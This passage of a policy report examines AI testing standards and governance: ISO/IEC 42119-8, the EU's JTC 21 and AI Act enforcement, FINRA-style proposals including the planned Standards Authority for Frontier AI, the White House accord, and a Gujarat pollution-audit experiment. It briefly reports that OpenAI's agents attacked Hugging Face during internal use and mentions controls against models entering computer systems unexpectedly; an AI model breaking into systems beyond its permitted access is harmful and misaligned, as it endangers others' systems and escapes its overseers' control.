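One current project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is closer to the government institutes' work. Singapore proposed it, and voting closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards body's listing, ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The German listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, gives 12 September as the project's start date. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as newly registered, although a working group had prepared a draft. At the usual pace, it would be published between March 2027 and September 2028.

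IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from two Singaporean agencies, calls the document the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. More than 250 experts were due to attend the April meeting in Singapore that discussed it. ISO, however, classes it as a technical specification, a type it uses when experts do not yet agree enough for a full International Standard. This type needs only a two-thirds majority in the committee.

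The proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* covers systems that take in and produce text, such as chatbots. The two main methods it deals with are benchmarking, in which testers score a system against criteria fixed in advance, and red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke it into harmful or faulty behaviour. The document would also explain how to interpret and record the results so that readers could compare assessments.

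Singapore based much of the proposal on what developers and government institutes already do, including two joint tests by the institutes' network. The proposal limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts because governments and companies mostly test that way today. It leaves out attacks such as data poisoning, which tampers with a model's training data. Relying on common practice is a sensible way to finish a first document, but it is weak evidence that a method finds the most serious dangers. A specification for text systems would also be a poor fit for an agent that breaks into computer networks.

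The proposal deliberately leaves out quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help for 1 percent of the prompts a tester might try. Someone who tries 50 prompts has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no failure, while someone who tries 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. Both could follow the specification and report that they had tested for dangerous answers. If the specification requires them to state how many prompts they used, readers could at least give less weight to the smaller test. But the proposal sets no limit on dangerous answers, and it gives no outside body the job of setting one.

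### Counting the members of JTC 21

ISO standards are voluntary, but some European ones have legal force. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, set up a committee on AI called JTC 21 in June 2021. Two years later, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in education, workplaces and courts. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

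It therefore matters who sits on JTC 21, but CEN and CENELEC do not publish its members' names. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published its own count of 143 people.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, with no breakdown given | 29 | 20% |

The researchers found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name, and they could not confirm every membership. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts took part, while ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) says over 300, so the count may have missed more than half of the members. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think some groups were more likely than others to mention their membership online. That seems optimistic, because a consultant looking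 for clients has more reason to advertise it than a civil servant does.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission called transparency a key principle of standards organisations. As quoted in the investigation, it also acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but said civil society was better represented than in work on other safety rules.

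In February 2026 the Commission gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. ETUC (2025), the European trade union confederation, says it chaired the task group that ran the survey, so industry did not lead it. However, the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission did not define "independents" or say how many people had answered.

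The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. In Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, corporations and consultancies together account for 78 of the 143 people. If the 24 consultants were counted as independent and the 29 unexplained cases were left out, 60 of the remaining 114 people, or 53 percent, would be non-corporate. Nobody outside the committee can tell whether the questionnaire classified consultants that way. Some consultants work for large technology companies and others don't, so it would help to know who their clients are, but they do not have to declare this publicly.

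### Votes and conflicts of interest

National standards bodies vote on the finished text, so the makeup of their committees matters as well as that of the drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the national AI committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation leaders have to present the position agreed in their home country.

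A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. That is a single anecdote, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also said that some large companies placed experts on several national committees.

The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, but they have no vote. The trade unions' organisation receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI. In slides from a January 2026 event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), it complained that it did not have an expert for each of the 34 national members and that its formal right to give an opinion had "limited teeth". The four organisations still have some influence over drafting,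 since the one for small firms leads the working group on the risk management standard.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the Commission's own conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups. The Commission refused because those rules would bar any company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. The need for technical knowledge is a good reason to let companies help draft standards, but a weaker reason to have no separate risk assessment, since JECFA gets data from companies without giving them seats. JTC 21 could keep its current members and send disputed questions of evidence to a small panel with no financial interest in the answer.

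The Commission partly checks the standards. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. They will also examine the final versions. They mainly check whether a standard meets the legal requirements and whether its tests are reproducible. The Commission says it cannot interfere with the technical content if the standard satisfies the law, but it can refuse to list a deficient standard and may then write its own specifications.

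Corporate Europe Observatory also asked for minutes and experts' affiliations to be published. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman wrote that transparency still needed attention and asked whether the Commission had any legal means to require more of it.

### Late standards

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. By July 2026, JTC 21 had published the quality management standard, but the standards on risk management, cybersecurity, bias and most other subjects the Act covers were still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission had pressed the committee to deliver the "long-overdue" texts. The Commission has also considered issuing guidance to fill the gaps.

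The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 caused part of the delay. American technology companies wanted Europe to adopt the standard for quality management, and the argument held up the quality management work by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some of its interviewees suspected companies of stalling, but it offers no proof.

A shortage of expertise is another likely cause. James Davenport, an academic who leads one of the working groups, appealed for more experts on the governance of datasets. His *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* includes an outline of a standard on bias. The section on how to measure bias, the part that most needs a scientific assessor, carries the note "help welcomed".

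### A different route for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Until harmonised standards exist for them, developers can show they comply by following a Code of Practice. Independent chairs, many of them academics, led the drafting of the Code, including Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the UN panel. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, but Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers got workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

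The final Code, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to bring in qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer cannot find a suitable one. Developers still propose and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the legal duties behind the Code apply to every developer that offers such a model in the EU.

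The European Commission's AI Office enforces those duties and has the legal right of access that Britain's institute lacks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. The Act postponed these enforcement powers until August 2026, so little is known about how the Commission will use them.

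The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission selects the members for their technical knowledge, and in 2025 it advertised for 60 people to serve two-year terms. Members must be independent of every AI developer, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or thinks that a model meets the conditions for the Act's strictest duties. The AI Office may then investigate but does not have to. Unlike the UN panel, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation.

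The Act lets company experts work on JTC 21, which the Commission thinks could not do without them, but bars them from the panel on frontier models, where outside expertise is scarcest. This difference makes sense if drafting rules and judging dangers are separate jobs, but it leaves a gap for high-risk systems, which have the committee and no comparable panel. The panel's weakness is that it depends on the Commission, which appoints its members, decides what to do about their alerts and also wants the European AI industry to succeed.

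### Whether advanced AI is ready for standards

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write or use standards and members of rival organisations. They chose fairness in large language models as their test case. Most interviewees thought international standards could help but saw problems with adoption, values, participation and speed.

Standards bodies are used to settling technical disputes, but fairness means different things to different people and under different laws. Under one American rule of thumb, a selection process is suspect if a protected group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to apply in Britain. Countries may find it easier to agree on dangerous capabilities, since few governments want criminals to have better cyberweapons, but they could still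 disagree about how much risk justifies delaying a model.

Older testing methods also fit language models badly. If a system sorts job applicants, a tester can count how many it selects from each group. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent measure for a language model, because it produces text for many purposes and its developer may update it often. Without an agreed method, a committee that works by consensus has little to put in a standard.

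Interviewees described participation as unequal. One said that large technology companies pay people well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Small firms and poorer countries were also underrepresented. Another interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Wider participation also caused problems, because new arrivals sometimes reopened questions that were nearly settled.

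Several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards work because they had no tradition of it and preferred faster industry groups. So large companies could dominate an AI standards committee that still lacked the people who know frontier models best. That would greatly weaken the usual excuse for industry's dominance, which is that regulators need its knowledge.

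Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should leave the "leading edge" alone and write broad standards on well-understood matters, such as how a company manages risk. They recommend relying on government institutes and industry consortia for detailed tests that change quickly. This advice fits the experience of Britain's institute, where a model passed the hardest cyber test on the first attempt. The study covers only one subject, and much of its evidence is the opinion of insiders, but its interviewees included people with no stake in defending ISO. Under the proposed division of labour, the question becomes whether those who write the detailed tests are independent, and some of the consortia belong to the industry.

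### The defence of private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for relying on private, voluntary standards. They call this a "second-best" approach and say critics should compare it with real governments, not with an ideal regulator. In their view, private standards draw directly on the people closest to the technology, adapt faster than laws and cross borders more easily. Standards can also compete, so users learn which practices work. They accept that industry may capture the process but think careful design and government support can keep the problem manageable.

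Their main evidence is the impressive record of standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption. But Roberts and Ziosi point out that internet companies needed common standards to make their products work together. Most AI safety standards protect other people from harm, and a developer can sell a model without one. Companies therefore have less reason to write a demanding standard or follow it, unless a government or a large customer insists.

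JTC 21's delays also count against the claim about speed, but only partly, because its standards have to fit a detailed law, which is harder than recording good practice. A purely voluntary committee would probably have finished sooner, perhaps by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 with its unsuitable definition of risk.

The critics have better evidence about who takes part than about how participation affects the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's count is incomplete, many of its most striking stories come from anonymous insiders, and it did not compare a finished standard with one written by a disinterested group. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the strongest example, because a regulator examined an existing text and found that it addressed the wrong issue. But the standard's original purpose may explain that problem just as well as industry capture does.

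Neither side has shown how such a committee would perform with a separate scientific assessor. Mueller and Yoo mostly compare private standards with government regulation, although the two can be combined. ISO/IEC 42119-8 would be an easy place to try this. Before the final vote, SC 42 could ask several government institutes to try out the draft in a blind comparison and publish the results.

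## The developers' planned standards authority and the FINRA model

The private standards that Mueller and Yoo defend are mostly voluntary. American stockbrokers, however, must follow rules written by a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which also inspects and punishes them. The brokers' fees fund FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a similar body for frontier AI, but their current plan leaves out the government agency.

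### How FINRA oversees brokers

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. It was formed in 2007, when an older brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to join, and FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. Members pay fees based mainly on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume.

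Suppose a firm has been selling risky bonds to retired customers who asked for safe ones. FINRA inspects all its members periodically, the riskier ones more often, and the firm must hand over any records the inspectors request. If they discover these sales, FINRA can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, and finally to a federal court.

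The SEC must also approve FINRA's rules, apart from some minor ones that take effect immediately. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules as well. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

The industry funds FINRA through compulsory fees. A broker who dislikes an inspection can't withhold the money or hire a more lenient inspector, so paying gives any one firm little leverage over FINRA.

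### FINRA's record

FINRA's best-known failure concerns Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage firm was a member. His fraud cost investors billions of dollars, and neither FINRA nor its predecessor had uncovered it when he confessed in December 2008. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board reviewed that case and another large fraud, run by the financier Allen Stanford. The committee found that FINRA's staff had missed chances to investigate Stanford despite warnings going back years.

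FINRA's defenders can reply that Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to regulate. The SEC, which had that power, also missed the fraud despite receiving detailed complaints.

The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru later studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, such as a customer dispute that ended in a settlement. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. To FINRA's credit, it publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which allowed the economists to count these cases.

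FINRA also inspects firms fairly often, and has generally visited even low-risk ones about once every four years. The SEC inspects investment advisers itself, and its staff reported in 2011 that the average adviser could expect a visit less than once every 11 years. An industry levy seems to have paid for more inspections than Congress did, though frequent inspections can still be poor.

An AI standards body's record would be much harder to judge than FINRA's. Researchers can count complaints from cheated investors, but the AI disasters that worry governments most would be rare, so a lax body could look successful for many years.

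### A supervised body for AI

In April 2026, Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA-style body for frontier AI. His July article added many of the details missing from other versions.

Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Only a handful of models on the market meet this threshold. The scale of training is a crude measure of what a model can do, so the government supervisor would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Thomas does not want members to control the threshold, since they could set it to suit themselves.

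Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. These rules would make it hard for developers to fill the board with friends or for a president to fill it with loyalists.

The technical staff would write the rules and design the tests, while separate enforcement staff would inspect the developers. A model would have to pass safety tests even if its developer used it only internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

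If the body was slow to write a rule, the supervisor could set a deadline and then write its own. Thomas thinks this threat is necessary because companies would otherwise write one set of rules that satisfied the law and stop there.

Thomas would build the supervisor on CAISI's model-testing staff and separate them from its parent agency, NIST. The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened the usual reason for preferring an independent agency, because the president can now dismiss the heads of such agencies at will. He therefore relies on the private board for independence from politicians and on the supervisor for protection against the industry.

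### From an essay to a stalled order

In June 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal regulation, and Google's included a FINRA-style body. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed his own version in an essay. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes it as a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis proposed a board of technical experts and reviews of up to 30 days, the same limit as in Executive Order 14409. He hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

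Thomas objects that governors don't need to have won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. He wants people with good judgement who are used to confronting companies, and compares them to activist investors. His view makes sense if the board mainly approves rules and settles disputes. But under his plan, the employees who judge how dangerous a model is would work under a board that includes the industry's governors. A board of scientists that both judged the danger and decided on release would have a different problem, because it would combine risk assessment with risk management.

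Days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator modeled on FINRA. The regulator would report to the SEC, which knows how to supervise such bodies but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to assess models for cyber or biological threats.

The plan for a body with federal oversight later stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* says the White House told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved.

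That condition may be impossible to meet. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If the White House needs Meta's agreement, Meta can prevent a supervised body by declining to join the talks.

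### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Most public information about the plan comes from The Information's unnamed sources.

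The companies have provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable lists its planned tasks:

- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define what the developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group has not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members want it to because they think CAISI has too few resources to test them thoroughly. SAFA would resemble a standards committee if it only set the rules and other organisations ran the tests. If it also ran the tests, the developers would own the organisation that assesses them.

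The group has considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, for chief executive. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were reportedly on a shortlist for chair. Choosing people from both parties might help SAFA survive a change of government, but it would not make SAFA independent of the companies that chose them.

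Scientific advisers without other ties are difficult to find, and two possible candidates both have them. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. If SAFA set the qualifications for outside evaluators, Barnes would be advising on rules that applied to METR. Both know the subject very well, so a sensible rule would let them advise on methods but not on decisions that affect OpenAI or METR.

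By early December 2026, the companies did not appear to have announced a launch, board or budget. Stan notes that the reports did not explain what enforcement powers SAFA would have. Without legal backing, SAFA could probably do little more than expel a member or publish criticism.

### What changes without a supervisor

Comparing FINRA, Thomas's design and SAFA on the five tests shows what the missing agency would have done. The SAFA column is partly inferred because the companies have settled or disclosed so little.

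| Test | FINRA | Thomas's design | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | A board with a majority of public governors | Industry and independent governors jointly, with a government veto | So far, a working group from the three companies |
| Who pays? | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Computing providers, through a compulsory levy | Probably the developers, by agreement |
| Who supplies data and access? | Members, who must open their records | Members, under a legal duty | Developers, if they choose to |
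| Who frames the question? | FINRA, but the SEC can change the rules | Staff and board, but the supervisor can demand or write a rule | The founding companies |
| Who controls publication? | FINRA, which publishes brokers' disciplinary records | Not specified | Not announced |

SAFA would be weakest at getting data and access from developers. FINRA can punish a broker who refuses to hand over records, but a developer could leave SAFA when an inspection went badly. The other members might criticise it, but they could also leave and might not want to make leaving harder.

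If three companies voluntarily fund most of the budget, each can threaten to withdraw about a third of it. FINRA's fees and Thomas's levy would both prevent this, because no member can stop paying and stay in business. The levy would also spread the cost more widely, since cloud companies would pass it on to all their customers.

The most serious gap in Thomas's otherwise thorough design is that he does not discuss whether the public could read the results of a model's safety tests. He would require public comment and written reasons for some of the supervisor's decisions. A statute could fix the gap by requiring that at least the main test findings be published.

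One advantage of leaving the government out is that the administration could not stop a private body from publishing its assessments as easily as it reportedly stopped CAISI. SAFA would be more independent of the White House than CAISI is, but much less independent of the developers. Thomas's board is meant to provide some protection from both, and SAFA could copy parts of it without waiting for a law. For instance, the companies could give independent governors a majority and promise several years of funding in advance.

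### Scarce engineers and slow agencies

Supporters of self-regulation first point to funding. Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be substantial and come mostly from industry, to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, the $10 million that CAISI was due to receive this year would cover ten engineers and leave nothing for computing. A body with 100 such engineers would need $100 million a year for their salaries alone, which the largest developers could easily afford.

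Companies also know the technology and can revise rules quickly as the technology changes. An American agency usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them before it can adopt a rule, and companies can then challenge the rule in court. Congress could exempt an AI regulator from these procedures and from the limits on civil service pay, but Thomas doubts it would. In his experience of American regulation, Congress grants such flexibility to self-regulatory organisations but not to government agencies.

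Rivalry could also help. If a safety rule burdens OpenAI more than Google, Google has a reason to make sure OpenAI obeys it. When a rule burdens all the members heavily, though, they share an interest in weakening it, and these are often the rules that an outside supervisor most needs to defend.

The argument for industry funding is persuasive, but it doesn't require industry control. A government could charge developers a fee to fund an assessor they don't run. The argument for speed depends on companies wanting the rule, and Thomas himself expects them to stop writing rules without pressure from a supervisor. SAFA would be fast but would lack that pressure, although fear of a future law might provide some.

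### Capture, rivals and the Constitution

Both of Berman's forms of capture would be present in SAFA from the start, because the founders would supply most of the information and choose who took part. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

Rival companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, but his company later signed the Paris Call, so he doesn't seem to object to safety commitments as such.

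A reasonable rule could favour the founders. Suppose SAFA required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply because they run their best models on computers they control. A company that lets customers download its models could not, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The rule might still be right, since a dangerous model that can't be recalled is a serious problem. But the companies that gain from the rule should not be the only ones to judge whether the danger justifies it.

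Joint decisions could also break American competition law. If three rivals agreed to delay their models, even for safety, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict supply. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national security, to sponsor an exempt voluntary agreement. Without the government, SAFA would have no such protection, so its lawyers might advise it to avoid the most important decisions.

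The constitutional objection applies mainly to a supervised body. American courts limit how much government power Congress can give private organisations, and generally require a public agency to have final authority. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could ban a model would probably need the same kind of review. A voluntary SAFA avoids the problem because it uses no government power, but it would face the problem if Congress made its rules binding without giving an agency control over them.

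Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would prefer a government regulator like the one for aviation, even though his company is helping to plan SAFA. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of aircraft, and an airline can't legally fly passengers in one that lacks a certificate. A similar regulator for AI would have the access and authority that SAFA lacks.

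But the aviation model also relies on the industry's engineers, because the FAA lets qualified employees of manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that Boeing had not given the FAA full information about the flight-control software involved, and Congress tightened the system in 2020. A government regulator that relies on a company's staff can therefore suffer from information capture too. Unlike a voluntary body, however, it can ground an aircraft, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX after the second crash.

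### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

Developers already have one joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023. Its members fund it through fees and their representatives sit on its board, according to its *Our mission* page. It concentrates on research and sharing good practice, and says it does not lobby. It also helped set up a fund for AI safety research, introduced in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

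The Forum gives competitors somewhere to compare methods and warn each other about newly discovered dangers. It does not license models or punish members, so it has less need to be independent. SAFA would set qualifications for auditors and define what the companies' promises mean, and outsiders would rely on those decisions. If members' representatives made up SAFA's board, as they do the Forum's, the developers would decide what counts as keeping their own promises.

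The second voluntary arrangement is the accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and review by a committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the timetable that officials and the companies announced on 3 December. Each company is to:

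- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026;
- announce by the same date how it will introduce controls, including ones to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways;
- have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027;
- aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by that date.

Unlike SAFA, the accord includes Meta. It also sets firm dates, which the reports about SAFA do not give. But it does not assign an outside body to write the standards, and each company hires its own auditor. The accord's first deadline may also pass before SAFA exists, in which case companies would choose auditors before anyone had agreed on what qualifications an auditor needs.

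In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies. This may be another text or the same one under a different name. He calls it a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The administration evidently prefers to ask companies for promises, and SAFA could end up deciding what those promises mean without ever having a supervisor.

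### How an American standard could spread

An industry standard from the United States could become the international one without a treaty. Suppose SAFA adopted a test of how much a model helps with cyberattacks and set the passing mark. OpenAI would run the test once and sell the same model in Kenya and Brazil. A Kenyan bank that can't test models itself might ask every supplier for a SAFA certificate. A French developer that wanted the bank's business would then have to take the test, and Kenya's regulator might find it easiest to cite the same passing mark in its guidance. The bank, the regulator and the French developer would be using a mark that none of them had helped to set.

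This is plausible because American institutions produced more than half of the notable models in the UN panel's count. But Chinese developers offer many capable models that anyone can download, so customers who found the American standard too strict could use those instead. The standard would probably spread fastest among banks, governments and other cautious buyers.

A supervised American body could put more pressure on foreign developers. Under Thomas's plan, cloud companies could not offer a foreign model in the United States unless the body had certified the American version. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no votes or board seats. Thomas defends this as normal, since foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not help write. He also argues that foreigners could not get the security clearances needed for some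 of the tests.

This is a fair defence of a rule for the American market, but a weaker one if the rule comes to apply worldwide. Google's framework would partly address this by having each country test its own developers' models and recognise other countries' approvals. That would suit countries with large developers and competent testers. A country with neither would be accepting other countries' approvals with none of its own to offer in return.

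Sudeep Shrivastava, who helps run the Indian government's AI programme, said in October that the United States and China should not set safety rules on their own, and that India and other countries should be consulted (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). In the same article, the computer scientist Mayank Vatsa complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Without its own tests, India would find it harder to show that an American threshold was wrong, even if it took part in the talks.

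Trade law would give SAFA little help, because a group of three companies would be even less open than the invitation-only body that the WTO's appeal judges rejected in the tuna dispute. SAFA could avoid this problem by submitting its texts to ISO, where other countries could change them before voting. But those countries would be starting from an American draft, and companies might already have built their testing around it.

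The founders seem to want some form of international rules. Hassabis has called for international standards, and on 4 December he backed ethical principles that King Charles launched with several AI companies at Buckingham Palace. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that these principles are not meant to shape future regulation. Sam Altman asked for national and international standards at the UN Security Council in September, and OpenAI has urged Washington to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI. None of the reports on SAFA explains how foreign governments would take part in it.

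The Paris Call could become a rival route to common technical standards, because its signatories also promised to develop them. But SAFA's founders are divided over it. When Canada announced its support in November, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed but Google had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Smaller countries could gain influence by acting together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. These countries could also share testing facilities. Developers would find it hard to give up so many customers, although governments that want the newest models might be tempted to admit them without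 these checks.

If SAFA published its test results in enough detail, these governments could use the same evidence and set a stricter limit, as countries can with JECFA's assessments of food. If it published only a pass or a fail, they would have to accept the developers' judgement of how much risk is tolerable or pay for their own tests.

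## Private AI evaluators and the evidence on who should pay an auditor

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, as do most audited businesses, from listed companies to flower growers. An auditor who wants to keep a client may go easy on it. Four economists measured how often this happens in the Indian state of Gujarat and tested a way to prevent it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

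In 1996 Gujarat's high court ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke. The written safeguards were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

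*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the factories, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an average audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

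The economists worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories, mostly textile plants. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
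- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers took surprise readings at some of those factories too, which let the researchers check the auditors' figures in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of the factories met the dust limit of 150 mg per cubic metre, and most of their readings fell just below it. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the readings in ordinary audits falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings.

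Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new rules. A firm's honesty therefore depended on its incentives, and replacing a few bad firms would not have solved the problem.

The factories' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, converts this to 28 percent. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator usually took its harshest measures, such as cutting off the electricity, when a factory's readings were more than ten times the limit, but rarely when they were slightly over it.

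The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false reports. It depends partly on extreme readings from a few factories under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1 percent. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had long records of violations.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The economists introduced the new rules as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that paying auditors from a central fund would have worked on its own.

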